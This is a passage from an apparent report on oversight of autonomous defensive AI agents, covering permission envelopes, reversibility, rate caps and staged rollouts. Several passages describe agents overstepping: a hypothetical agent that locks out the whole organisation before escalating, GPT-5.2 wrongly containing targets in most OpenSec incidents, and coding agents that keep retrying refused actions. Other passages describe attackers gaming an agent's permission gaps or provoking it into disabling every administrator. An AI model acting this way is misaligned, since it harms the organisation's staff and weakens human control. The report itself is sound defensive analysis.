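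Kang and colleagues would return the agent to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing, and require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. But a migration can produce several suspicious signs at once, such as mass renaming and heavy disk activity, so the two signs must be ones a migration wouldn't cause together. An attacker who knows the maintenance calendar, or can interrupt the feed that delivers it, can also time an attack for when the agent must ask permission.

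A company can at least measure how quickly its software detects a change. Dykstra recommends attaching each permission to the assumptions behind it, which here would include that nobody is migrating the server. He uses the term "invalidation latency" for the time a system takes to recognise that an assumption has failed. An auditor could enter a mock migration in the change calendar and time how long the software keeps its authority to isolate the server. If it keeps that authority for an hour, every migration that is unannounced or announced late carries at least an hour's risk.

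Kang and colleagues also misclassify the response in this scenario. They place all of it in the reversible state, s1, but earlier in the paper they use freezing a service principal on a critical workload as their example of the high-impact state, s2. They require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identity, and they mention no such approval in the scenario. If the response were labeled s2, it would probably fail the audit's test of human oversight, which it now passes. When an agent combines several steps into one response, it is safest to label the whole response by its most serious step.

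In the other scenario, the agent has authority to revoke credentials across the organisation. Maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, so the time-based one-time codes that staff use to log in stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and locks everyone out, and only then escalates to a person. With equal weights, L would be 2 if nobody could have intervened, before counting any breach of the safe harbour. Kang and colleagues would replace this power with narrower ones, such as limiting login attempts or blocking particular sources.

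These scenarios are hypothetical. Kang and colleagues call the audit results illustrative and take no measurements from a working SOC. The scenarios are most useful for showing what a company would have to write down and how easily it could leave something out.

### What happens when software enforces the list

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a simple envelope against simulated attacks. A language model investigates an alert and must finish with a report in a fixed format. A separate program changes the network only after checking that the report has the required fields and that the requested action is on the agent's list of permitted actions. In these trials, the only action on the list was blocking a network connection.

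The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware group that hit the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. It moved through a small company network, connected to the attacker's server and stole files. Barbieri and colleagues tried two agents, one looking for the connection and the other for the theft. They ran each agent three times with each of three language models, for 18 trials in total.

The agents produced 13 valid blocks, each 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. Each block limited the attacker to one infected machine and no stolen files. The checking program rejected four responses, and in the remaining trial the model reported that it had not confirmed an attack. Each of the five trials without a block ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files.

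Barbieri and colleagues ran no comparison without the format check, so it is unclear whether the four rejected responses would have stopped the attack. In three of them, the model wrote a prose analysis and never requested an action in the required form, so there was nothing to execute unless another program tried to extract a command from the prose. In the fourth, the model produced eight intermediate reports but left the report out of its final answer. Acting on the last intermediate report might have stopped the attack, though Barbieri and colleagues warn that the model could have since abandoned that conclusion. The check therefore prevented between zero and four containments in 18 trials.

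Better models would probably lose fewer blocks to formatting errors. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three, produced a valid block in all six of its trials, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini did so in two. A program that asked the model to resend a badly formatted report might also recover some of the lost blocks within seconds. The rejections were about format, and no agent asked for an action outside its list, so the trials don't show how much protection a defender loses when the list is too short.

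Another 18 runs never reached the agent because the companies hosting the models had retired two of the model names and rejected a setting that the experiment used with a third. Barbieri and colleagues sensibly leave these runs out of their results, since they aren't evidence of how the models behave. But a SOC that depended on one of those models would have had no defender.

The larger gap is that every trial included a real attack, so an agent that blocked something every time would have scored perfectly. *OpenSec* (2026) tested restraint. GPT-5.2 contained something in all 40 of its simulated incidents, and in 33 of them it wrongly contained at least one thing. Only 37.5% of its containment actions came after it had retrieved trusted evidence about the target. All four models tested identified the real threat when they acted. The two experiments used different attacks and instructions,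 so the error rate may not carry over, but a list of approved actions would not have prevented mistakes of this kind, because an agent allowed to isolate machines can still isolate the wrong one.

An envelope can reduce such mistakes by requiring evidence about the target as well as a permitted action. For example, it could allow isolation only after the agent has retrieved trusted records about that machine. Barbieri and colleagues plan a weaker check, which requires the target to appear in the data the agent retrieved, but in these trials they applied it only after the runs. This check would stop an agent from blocking an address it had made up, but not a real address that it wrongly suspected.

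The target also has to be described narrowly enough that blocking it doesn't stop harmless traffic. In one trial, a single address received harmless monitoring data on port 9200 and the attacker's traffic on port 8888. (A port is a number that separates different services at the same address.) Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring, but the agent also specified the port, so the block didn't affect it.

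As a further safeguard, *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes testing each containment action on a digital copy of the network before using it on the real one. This could reveal that a machine is the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find one another by name. The copy has to be up to date, though, or the test will miss a recent change just as the agent missed the migration.

### The cost of a narrow envelope

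If the envelope is too narrow, the software can't stop attacks it has recognised. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns designers of training simulators that a very short list of actions can keep a defender from performing as well as it could in practice. But a long, detailed list makes it harder for software that learns by trial and error to learn which action to use, so adding actions doesn't always make it more effective.

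The nearest measurements come from AI agents that write code, so they don't directly test defensive AI. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under several security policies. Under a strict policy based on NIST guidance, agents were refused at least one action in 675 of 2,051 trials. On the tasks the restrictions affected, failed trials contained 2.7 times as many refused actions as successful trials. The restrictions may have caused some of those failures, but an agent that is already failing may also try more actions and so meet more refusals.

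The agents also tended to keep trying after a refusal. Trials that ran into the ban on outgoing network connections averaged 10.5 such refusals each. For a coding agent, this wastes some time and computing, but a defensive agent that did the same during a ransomware attack could use up the decision window on an action it would never be allowed to take, when it could have called an analyst at the first refusal.

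Ghanem accepts that organisations will want to widen their envelopes, and he prefers this to letting staff approve actions with less and less attention. He treats each widening as a formal decision, recorded under the name of the person who made it. To decide well, that person needs to know which refused actions would have stopped an attack and which would have shut down something harmless. Staff can work this out afterwards if the software logs every refusal. Without that log, the person deciding sees the damage from attacks that got through but not the outages the envelope prevented, so the evidence will always seem to favour giving the machine more authority.

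## Restricting automatic action to what can be undone

A list of permitted actions can limit the damage when software isolates the wrong machine if it contains only actions that people can reverse, though it doesn't prevent the mistake. The software may then disconnect a laptop overnight without asking, because an analyst can reconnect it in the morning if the software was wrong, but it must wait for a person to approve wiping the laptop.

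### Containing a laptop and releasing it

Suppose the software suspects that an accountant's laptop is running an attacker's program. A reversible containment goes like this:

1. The software records the laptop's current state, including its network rules and whether the accountant's login is active.
2. It blocks every connection except the one the security team needs to reach the laptop.
3. It notifies the analyst on duty and the accountant of what it has done and why.
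4. The analyst investigates, and removes the attacker's program if she finds one.
5. She releases the laptop and checks that it really is back on the network.

A design can easily omit the record of the prior state, which causes problems at release. Suppose the software disables an account that the personnel department had already disabled because its owner had left. If release just enables the account, a former employee regains access. But restoring a full copy of the old settings erases any legitimate changes that administrators made during the investigation. It is safer for the software to record its own change and reverse only that.

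Poor notification can make a correct containment look like an attack, and people can't sensibly undo an action that they have mistaken for an attack. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from the spring of 2025, in which a user typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Microsoft's software had disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that the software had done this, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called an emergency that drew in the organisation's security leadership.

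### From a quarantined email to a wiped disk

Common responses differ a good deal in how completely people can reverse them.

| Action | How people reverse it | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email | Release it to the inbox | The time the reader waited |
| Block an outside address | Delete the rule | Connections that failed meanwhile |
| Isolate a device | Reconnect it | Interrupted work and transfers |
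| Disable an account | Enable it | Working time, and automatic jobs that failed |
| End a login session | The user logs in again | The session itself and any unsaved work |
| Reset a password | Issue a new one | Service from programs that had stored the old one, until someone updates them |
| Delete a file | Restore a saved copy | The file, if nobody kept a copy |
| Rebuild a machine | Restore data from a backup | Changes since the backup, and evidence of the attack |
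| Wipe a disk | Restore data from a backup, if one exists | Everything the backup lacks |

The top and bottom of the table are uncontroversial, but a company needs a definition of "reversible" to classify the actions in the middle. *SENTINEL-RL* counts ending a live session as reversible, although nobody can resume the same session afterwards. A workable rule might be that an action is reversible if staff can restore normal service within a stated time and without losing data. Under that rule, the software could isolate an office laptop but might not be allowed to end a session on a database that is halfway through an update.

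Reversible actions can also be better for the investigation. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant, told CSO Online that people used to pull the power plug on an infected computer, which destroys the evidence in its memory. Isolation leaves the computer running, so analysts can still examine it.

### Undoing the setting and undoing its consequences

Suppose the software wrongly isolates the server that delivers a hospital's blood-test results, and an analyst releases it four hours later. The release restores every setting, but it doesn't undo any harm to patients whom doctors treated without test results during those four hours.

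In the formula for monthly loss, then, reversibility reduces the cost of a wrong action only to the extent that it shortens the outage. If isolating a company's order server costs $250 a minute, releasing it after ten minutes limits the loss to $2,500, while releasing it after two hours brings the loss to $30,000. The isolation can be undone in the same way in both cases, but the length of the outage depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake, has the authority to reverse it and is confident enough to do so. If a company has nobody on duty at weekends, a reversible action can still cause a two-day outage.

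Another approach is to make the action less disruptive. *Automatic attack disruption*, a post on Microsoft's blog (AvivSharon, 2025), describes extending the partial containment of domain controllers to other essential servers, such as those that assign network addresses, so that they can also keep working. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of the security company Palo Alto Networks similarly recommends having software reduce a user's privileges or require an extra login check while analysts investigate, rather than immediately quarantining the whole machine.

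The user loses a minute to the extra check if the alarm is false, but the attacker may keep some access to the machine if it is real. Neither vendor reports how many attacks succeed because of the milder response. It seems sensible when the evidence is weak and the attack is slow, but full isolation is probably worth the disruption when ransomware is already encrypting files.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

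Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender products, carried out the containments at both QNET and the manufacturer. It is the clearest example of deployed software that takes reversible actions without approval.

Microsoft describes a three-stage process in which the software combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and then contains them. A single suspicious file is not supposed to trigger containment. Before releasing a new detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, where it records its verdicts without acting on them.

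There are four main actions:

- **Contain a device:** block communication with a suspicious device.
- **Isolate a device:** cut a compromised device off from nearly everything except security services. Microsoft still labels this action a preview.
- **Disable a user:** suspend the account in the directory, the central record of who may log in.
- **Contain a user:** have each protected machine refuse the account, while the account itself stays active in the directory.

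The difference between the last two matters because attackers can also use an undo control. An intruder who has taken over the domain controller can re-enable an account that the software disabled there. Microsoft gives this as a reason for user containment, which sends the block to every protected machine so that no single server can lift it. Depending on the attack, those machines may refuse the account's logins, block its access to shared files or end its open sessions.

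To reverse an action, staff open the incident, select the machine or account and choose to release or enable it. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* also describes an action centre that lists automatic and manual actions together. Microsoft's assurance that the security team can undo every automatic action is reasonable if it refers to settings, but it can't cover sessions the software has ended or work that people couldn't do in the meantime.

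#### How often it is wrong

In its marketing, Microsoft claims 99.99% confidence for the software, but in its technical documentation it promises only that containment has a precision of 99% or higher. Precision is the share of detections that turn out to be correct.

Microsoft also states on the marketing page that it disabled or contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If that number covers every account the software acted on, 99% precision would mean about 1,200 wrongful lockouts, and 99.99% would mean about 12. The calculation is rough, because the two pages may define accuracy differently and Microsoft may have left mistakes out of the 120,000. But a company deciding whether to let the software act on its order server would want to know which precision figure is closer to the truth.

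Microsoft's own experts and models classify the detections as right or wrong, and there seems to be no independent measurement of the false-positive rate. The laboratory trials by Prinos and Brush couldn't measure it because nobody was working on the machines. Each customer can partly measure its own rate by counting the containments in its action centre that staff released after finding no attack.

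#### Exempting a machine

A company that wants a person to approve any action on its order server can exempt the server. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that security administrators can exclude accounts, network addresses and groups of devices. For a group of devices, they choose one of five levels, from full automation, through approval for changes in certain folders, to no automatic response. The choice also affects the software's automatic investigations, so a company that only wants to prevent isolation may lose some help with diagnosis.

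Microsoft's documentation advises against exclusions because they weaken the defence. To opt out of the whole feature, customers must submit a support request explaining why. They then still get alerts, but no automatic action. A spokesperson was more relaxed when CSO Online asked, recommending "targeted, intentional configuration" over a blanket opt-out, which makes exclusions sound like a normal control.

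Microsoft cites an attack on a multinational organisation in early 2024 as evidence of what happens to machines outside its protection. The organisation used Microsoft's security software on about 2,100 user devices and a competitor's on about 1,000 servers. Microsoft's software protected more than 99% of the user devices in the second wave, while the attackers encrypted every server. Microsoft is describing a competitor's product, and servers differ from laptops in many ways besides their security software. Still, the case illustrates why an excluded server needs some other quick defence, such as an analyst on duty.

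### Attackers who provoke a containment

If software reliably cuts off any account that behaves like an attacker's, an attacker can get an account cut off by misusing it. Enriquez (2026) defines this as an attack method in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The attacker creates activity that the software will classify as an attack with high confidence, and the software then shuts out the organisation's own people.

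According to CSO Online, Enriquez built a test network with 18 user identities and imitated an intruder working by hand across several of them. Microsoft's software disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator, and the domain became inaccessible.

High precision gives little protection here. To the extent that Enriquez used those accounts for hostile activity, the software flagged them correctly, so containing them would count as a success in an accuracy figure. The harm came from how many accounts the software disabled and what one of them was for, and an accuracy figure for individual detections measures neither.

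The test also shows that an action that is reversible in principle can't always be reversed in practice. Re-enabling an account is easy, but someone has to log in to do it, and nobody inside the organisation can if the software has disabled every administrator. An organisation therefore needs at least one emergency account that the software isn't allowed to disable and that doesn't depend on the domain it may be needed to restore. This account is an exclusion of the kind Microsoft warns about and would be valuable to an attacker, so it makes sense to keep its password offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

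It is hard to know how serious the threat is outside a laboratory. Eighteen accounts is a small number, and an intruder who can convincingly misuse thousands of accounts already has plenty of other ways to do harm. But an attacker might only need to lock out the few people who know how to restore the backups. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, warns that attackers could delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts.

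Enriquez calls for safeguards that consider an identity's privileges and for limits on the effect across the whole system. In practice, the software might need approval before disabling the last working administrator, and a limit on how many accounts it could disable at once would keep some staff logged in. Both measures also help an intruder who really does control those accounts, because the accounts stay active longer. Microsoft declined to comment on the research but rightly told CSO Online that even minutes of extra access can do significant damage.

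### A design that writes its own reversal scripts

*SENTINEL-RL*, a September 2026 design from Indiana University, explicitly limits autonomous action to what can be undone. The software may look things up freely, and it may carry out reversible containments, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second AI model has checked the reasoning. Irreversible actions need a person's approval. For every action it proposes, the software must write a script that staff can run with one click to reverse it. It tests containments on a digital copy of the network before carrying them out.

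The experiments tested a different part of the system. The researchers trained it on records of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security testers had staged attacks during normal work. On eight days of records it hadn't seen, 91% of what it flagged was a real attack, and it found 87% of the attack events. The median time from the first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.33 seconds, with 60% of it spent writing the explanation. According to the paper's summary, this time includes human approval, but the breakdown of the stages ends when the recommendation appears.

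The trained component chooses among five actions. Four are lookups and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict, so none of them contains an attack. The paper therefore has no results on whether the reversal scripts work, whether the digital copy predicts outages or how much damage the approval rule would allow. It also claims that training penalised disruption to the business, but the training reward it describes gave a point for a correct verdict and nothing for an incorrect one. Nothing in that reward would teach the software that isolating a server is worse than isolating a laptop.

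The paper's rules for approval are also inconsistent. One passage requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure, while another allows reversible containment to go ahead automatically. The paper also lists disconnecting a host as irreversible, even though reconnecting one is simple and Microsoft treats isolation as something staff can lift at any time.

This last disagreement probably comes from whether "reversible" refers to a machine's settings or to the consequences of changing them. Staff can restore an isolated server's connection, but if the server is important, they can't undo the hours of lost service. A company that applied the stricter reading, which counts those consequences, to every machine would have required an analyst to approve the isolation at QNET. That reading may well suit this particular system, though, because at 91% precision about one in eleven automatic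 isolations would hit a harmless machine.

The reversal scripts are a good idea that still needs testing. Writing a script to reconnect one machine is easy, but a response that changes firewall rules, ends sessions and freezes an account has to be reversed in the right order. An error may only show up during an outage. A script that the software has just written and nobody has run doesn't meet Ghanem's condition of tested automatic restoration.

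### The intruder who stays

If software is only allowed to contain an attack, the attacker's tools, stolen passwords and spare accounts stay in place until a person approves their removal. Microsoft's own cases show how attackers use that time.

In August 2023, an intruder reset the password of a medical research laboratory's main administrator account at about four on a Friday morning. Microsoft's software contained the account before the attack had any impact, but the laboratory's security team still had to end the attacker's sessions on two servers and disable the account in the directory. Two months earlier, attackers began an attack on an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening. The software contained the account they were using, and when they returned later that day with other accounts, it contained those too.

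Containment doesn't always hold attackers for long. At the manufacturer whose domain controller the attackers reached, Microsoft's software had contained an ordinary user's account, but they then obtained an administrator's credentials, possibly through machines the software didn't cover. In another intrusion Microsoft investigated, the software blocked an administrator's account, and the attacker responded by resetting passwords, including that account's, and trying to steal a backup device's credentials. An intruder who gets into the backups can destroy the copies staff would need to reverse the damage.

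The drawback of restricting software to containment is therefore whatever harm the attacker manages to do before a person completes the response. That may be very little if an organisation has staff on duty around the clock, but if a small business doesn't read its alerts until Monday, an intruder has the weekend to do damage.

No published study appears to compare containment alone with full automatic removal. The nearest figure is for a different feature of Microsoft's software, one that investigates alerts and removes malware. By default, this feature originally waited for approval. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee announced that the default would become full automation for customers testing new features, as it already was for new customers (israelcohen, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, 2021). Over the previous year, fully automated customers had 40% more high-confidence malware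 samples removed than customers with lower levels of automation.

If both groups had faced the same malware, the customers who kept an approval step would have removed about 71% as much of it. But the customers chose their own settings, and those who chose full automation may have had more machines or more infections. The figure counts samples removed, not damage prevented, and it leaves out harmless files the software removed by mistake. It is also old, and Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* later repeated it, still describing it as data from "the past year".

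israelcohen lists an option to undo removals, on one device or across an organisation, among the reasons for the new default. This option gives people a way to take back control, but it also helped justify no longer asking for their approval. That may have been a good trade for malware files, because software that keeps a copy of what it removes can restore the file, which makes removal about as reversible as isolation.

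Even so, a wrong removal can be difficult for customers to diagnose. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that Defender mistook root certificates from the company DigiCert for malware and removed them. Computers use these certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. The vendor restored them in a later Defender update. A customer that required human approval for removals would have had a chance to catch the error first, if its analyst recognised the certificates and trusted her own judgement over the software's detection.

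## Rate limits and staged release

An analyst can reconnect one wrongly isolated laptop in a few minutes, but if the software has wrongly isolated a thousand, the company may be without some of them for days. Recoverable control therefore depends on how many mistakes the software can make before somebody stops it, as well as on how easily each one can be undone. Rate limits and staged release both limit the number of mistakes.

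### A ceiling on mistakes

Suppose a company allows its software to isolate ten devices a minute, and a fault makes the software treat every device as infected. The cap sets a ceiling on the damage:

> Wrong actions ≤ permitted rate × time until somebody stops the software

If staff take 15 minutes, the software can isolate at most 150 devices. The company can calculate this maximum without knowing the software's false-positive rate, which is useful because those rates are poorly measured. The maximum also holds if an attacker deliberately triggers the containments. In Enriquez's test network, a limit of one disabled account every five minutes would have spread the 18 lockouts over 85 minutes, which might have left an administrator logged in long enough to intervene.

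The cap has to cover the whole system, because five agents that can each isolate ten devices a minute can together isolate 50. Even ten a minute comes to 28,800 devices over an unattended weekend, so a company also needs a limit on the total, at which the software halts until a person restarts it.

People also take longer to stop a fault than to notice it. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a case at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites. An automated clean-up task, not a defensive system, caused the outage. The task was supposed to remove a few customers' blocks of internet addresses, but a bug made it request the full list of 4,306 blocks and start deleting them all. In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100, or 22 a minute on average, and some customers' services became unreachable.

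Cloudflare's staff were responding to failures after 17 minutes but needed another 33 to find and stop the task. If the pace was steady, about two-thirds of the withdrawals happened while they were responding. The task withdrew 22 blocks a minute. Nobody had chosen that rate as a safety limit, but it was slow enough that three-quarters of the blocks were never withdrawn. Restoring the withdrawn blocks took more than four hours, partly because a bug had also removed the settings of about 300 of them.

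### When an attack outruns the cap

A cap weakens the defence only if an attack spreads faster than the software may respond. Suppose an attacker starts with one device and the number of infected devices doubles every five minutes. At any moment, that number is growing by about 13.9% of itself per minute (the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, divided by five). Software that may isolate ten devices a minute can keep up while the attacker gains fewer than ten a minute:

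> 0.139 × infected devices < 10, so infected devices < 72

The attacker reaches 72 devices about 31 minutes after the first infection. If the software starts after 25 minutes, when 32 devices are infected, it clears the network in about four minutes. If it starts after 30 minutes, with 64 infected, it needs about 16 minutes and 157 isolations. If it starts after 35 minutes, with 128 infected, it never catches up. Ten minutes later, the attacker holds 296 devices, even with the software working at its full permitted speed.

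Raising the cap gains less time than one might expect.

| Cap per minute | Infected devices at which spread outruns it | Time since first infection | Most wrong isolations in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 31 minutes | 150 |
| 20 | 144 | 36 minutes | 300 |
| 100 | 721 | 47 minutes | 1,500 |

Doubling the cap gains five minutes, the time the infection takes to double, but it also doubles the number of machines the software could wrongly isolate. Starting five minutes earlier helps just as much without raising that number. A company would therefore usually do better to speed up detection than to raise the cap, unless acting earlier means acting on much weaker evidence.

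Ransomware can spread far faster than this. If infections doubled every minute, a cap of ten isolations a minute would be too low once the attacker held 14 devices, less than four minutes after the first infection. A company that expects such attacks needs either a much higher cap or software that acts when only the first few machines are infected.

The model also leaves out false alarms, in which the software isolates a healthy device. Each false alarm means one fewer isolation for an infected device. If half of all isolations are false alarms, the effective cap is five a minute, and the attack outruns it after about 26 minutes. An attacker might deliberately use up the cap by making healthy devices look infected.

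A single cap for the whole network also works poorly when machines differ greatly in value. In the earlier worked example, a wrong isolation cost $2,000 for a laptop and $30,000 for an order server, so 150 wrong isolations would cost $300,000 for laptops and $4.5 million for servers. The company could allow ten laptop isolations a minute but only one server isolation, which would reduce the maximum loss from wrong server isolations to $450,000.

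### Slowing the attacker instead

Some of the earliest research on rate limits applied them to attackers' traffic, specifically to worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without human help. This research is a precedent for defensive AI but not a test of it. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to the same few, and proposed limiting how often any computer could connect to new machines.

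Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a working version at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. It runs on each computer and handles outgoing connections like this:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has recently contacted, and lets connections to them through immediately.
2. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue.
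3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue.
4. If 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all further ones.

In ordinary use, computers rarely contact more than one new machine a second, so people hardly notice the throttle. A fast worm fills the queue of delayed connections almost immediately. In the laboratory, the throttle stopped a real worm, Nimda-D, in under a second. Twycross and Williamson chose to delay connections instead of dropping them so that a false positive would only make the user wait briefly, which made it reasonable to leave the administrator out of the decision.

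The throttle works less well against slower worms. A worm making two new connections a second would take about 100 seconds to fill the queue, and one making less than one a second would never fill it. The throttle also protects other machines more than the one it runs on, because it stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it. Twycross and Williamson found that installing it on 75% of machines substantially reduced the spread, but a company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

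Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), asked how fast and how widespread any containment would have to be. They based their simulations on Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001 and reached 2,000 new ones a minute at its peak. Most of the affected machines took 16 days to get a repair. The simulations used the standard equation for an epidemic:

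> di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which each infected machine reaches others. Early on, almost every target is healthy, so the infection grows exponentially, as in the five-minute example. Growth later slows as the worm runs out of targets. Under this equation, the five-minute attack would never exceed ten new infections a minute in a network of fewer than about 290 devices, though most devices might be infected before the software caught up.

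Moore and colleagues compared blocking the addresses of infected machines with filtering out traffic that matched the worm's content. They concluded that a successful system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths. In most realistic deployments, the system still couldn't effectively contain some aggressive worms. A single company can cover its own network much more completely than anyone can cover the internet, so the speed requirement carries over to a company better than the coverage requirement does.

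They also warned against planning for the average outbreak, because a worm that finds a few vulnerable machines early spreads much faster. In simulations, a worm like Code-Red had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average after four hours, but a defender who wanted to be ready for 95 outbreaks in 100 had to plan for 80%. If a company sets its cap by the average doubling time, the cap will likewise be too low when a worm spreads faster than average.

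According to Moore and colleagues, a throttle on every machine could slow a worm by up to ten times, though its growth would still be exponential. If the doubling time in the five-minute example rose to 50 minutes, the attack would take nearly eight hours to outpace a cap of ten isolations a minute. Raising the cap tenfold while the doubling time stayed at five minutes would gain less than 17 minutes. Slowing suspicious connections can therefore give a capped defender and the people supervising it much more time than raising the cap would.

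### One change that reaches every machine

A cap on isolations does not prevent a single action from affecting the whole network. Sending a faulty detection rule to 10,000 machines counts as one action, so a limit of ten actions a minute would allow it.

Staged release deals with this by dividing the machines into groups. The operator applies the change to a small group, often called a canary group, and watches for crashes or a jump in alerts. If the group stays healthy for a set time, the change moves to a larger group. If not, the operator withdraws it, and most machines never receive it.

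#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can detect and block attacks that ordinary programs can't. On 19 July 2024, an update to this software crashed the Windows machines it was meant to protect. According to the preliminary review the company published five days later, it had released the update at 04:09 UTC as a routine way to collect data on possible new attack techniques (CrowdStrike, 2024).

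CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a rule in the update that compared 21 pieces of information about an event, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never tried to read it, and several of these rules had worked on customers' machines. The program that checked new rules was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

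The faulty rule was hand-written and separate from CrowdStrike's AI models, so the case is a precedent for defensive AI rather than an example of it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that such rules had not gone through the same tests and reviews as software updates. Withdrawing a bad rule doesn't restart machines that have already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), by 24 July the number of its Windows installations online was slightly more than 97% of the number the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%.

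CrowdStrike has since added a check for missing inputs and tests that exercise every field. New rules now go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose where and when they receive updates, but if most of them choose to go last, the early groups may not include the unusual machines on which a fault would show up.

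Even a short first stage would almost certainly have caught this fault, because a machine crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of event the rule checked. Waiting would also have reduced protection only slightly, since the update was meant to collect data on possible attack techniques, not to stop an attack in progress.

#### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each visit to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider, which Cloudflare rebuilt every five minutes and sent to its whole network. In its report on the 18 November outage, Cloudflare (2025) called this speed critical because attackers change tactics quickly.

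That day, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in the file, which pushed it past the software's limit of 200 traits. Websites on the newer version of Cloudflare's software returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real people too.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Updated parts of the database produced bad files and the rest produced good ones, so the network failed and recovered every few minutes. Engineers suspected an attack. The first errors appeared at 11:28 and an automated test detected the problem within three minutes, but staff didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. Staging the database change gave little protection because the resulting files still went to the whole network at once.

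#### Cloudflare, December 2025

The outage of 5 December began while Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall held the first 128 kilobytes of each request in memory to inspect it for attacks. Engineers started raising this limit to one megabyte to protect as many sites as possible.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that it was releasing this protective change gradually that day. During the rollout, engineers found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed an old programming error, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

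Two weeks later, *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, linked the change that caused the outage to the need to get ahead of attackers. But the urgent part was the larger inspection size, which Cloudflare was already releasing in stages. According to Cloudflare, the testing tool was unnecessary at the time and had no effect on customers' traffic. Switching it off gradually would not have directly delayed any protection, although it might have delayed the larger inspection size if engineers wanted the tool off before continuing that release.

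Cloudflare used a kill switch built to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. It had used the switch in several earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule. An emergency control can fail like any other change, so operators need to test it on every kind of rule it may have to disable.

#### What the two companies changed

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both released software more carefully than the data that controls it. Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and reversed it automatically if problems appeared, but its settings and data files skipped those steps. For defensive AI, the equivalent data would include a language model's instructions, the list of approved actions and the confidence required for isolation. A change to any of these could alter the behaviour of every copy at once.

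Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now releases settings progressively "in most cases", with automatic reversal. If its software can't read a file, it now keeps using the last good one, or lets traffic through if there isn't one. Both fallbacks protect customers from an outage, but letting traffic through gives up some protection against bots, so it wouldn't suit every defence.

A company can release updates in stages even when they are frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of one of its systems in a week, with several often moving through the groups at the same time. It sends them to free-plan customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical services. Customers on the free plan therefore take more of the risk from faulty updates, but they also get new protections earlier.

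### Customers who wait for protection

While an operator watches the early groups, everyone else remains exposed to the threat the update is meant to stop. Suppose a security company has 10,000 customers, and attackers use a new technique against one randomly chosen customer every hour. The company releases a defence to 1% of customers for an hour, to 10% for the next three hours and then to everyone.

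In the first hour, 99% of customers lack the defence, so the expected number of victims is 0.99. Over the next three hours, with 90% unprotected, it is another 2.7. The delay therefore costs about 3.7 successful attacks. If the update is faulty and the first group reveals it, the stages save 9,900 customers from a crash. Suppose an attack does 100 times as much harm as a crash. Staging then pays if:

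> Chance of a faulty update > (3.7 × 100) ÷ 9,900, or about 3.7%

If fewer than one update in 27 is faulty, releasing this one immediately does less harm on average than staging it. If the company instead watches the first group for only ten minutes before releasing to everyone, the delay allows about 0.17 attacks on average. Staging then does less harm as long as more than one update in 600 is faulty. When nobody is using the technique yet, the delay allows no attacks, so staging is clearly better.

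Ten minutes is enough to reveal a fault that crashes machines straight away, as CrowdStrike's did, but not a rule that mistakes payroll software for malware if the company runs payroll once a month. Microsoft's advice to watch a new blocking rule for 30 days before enforcing it makes sense for faults of this kind. Not letting the rule block anything during that time makes the wait safer for users, but it also means the rule stops no attacks.

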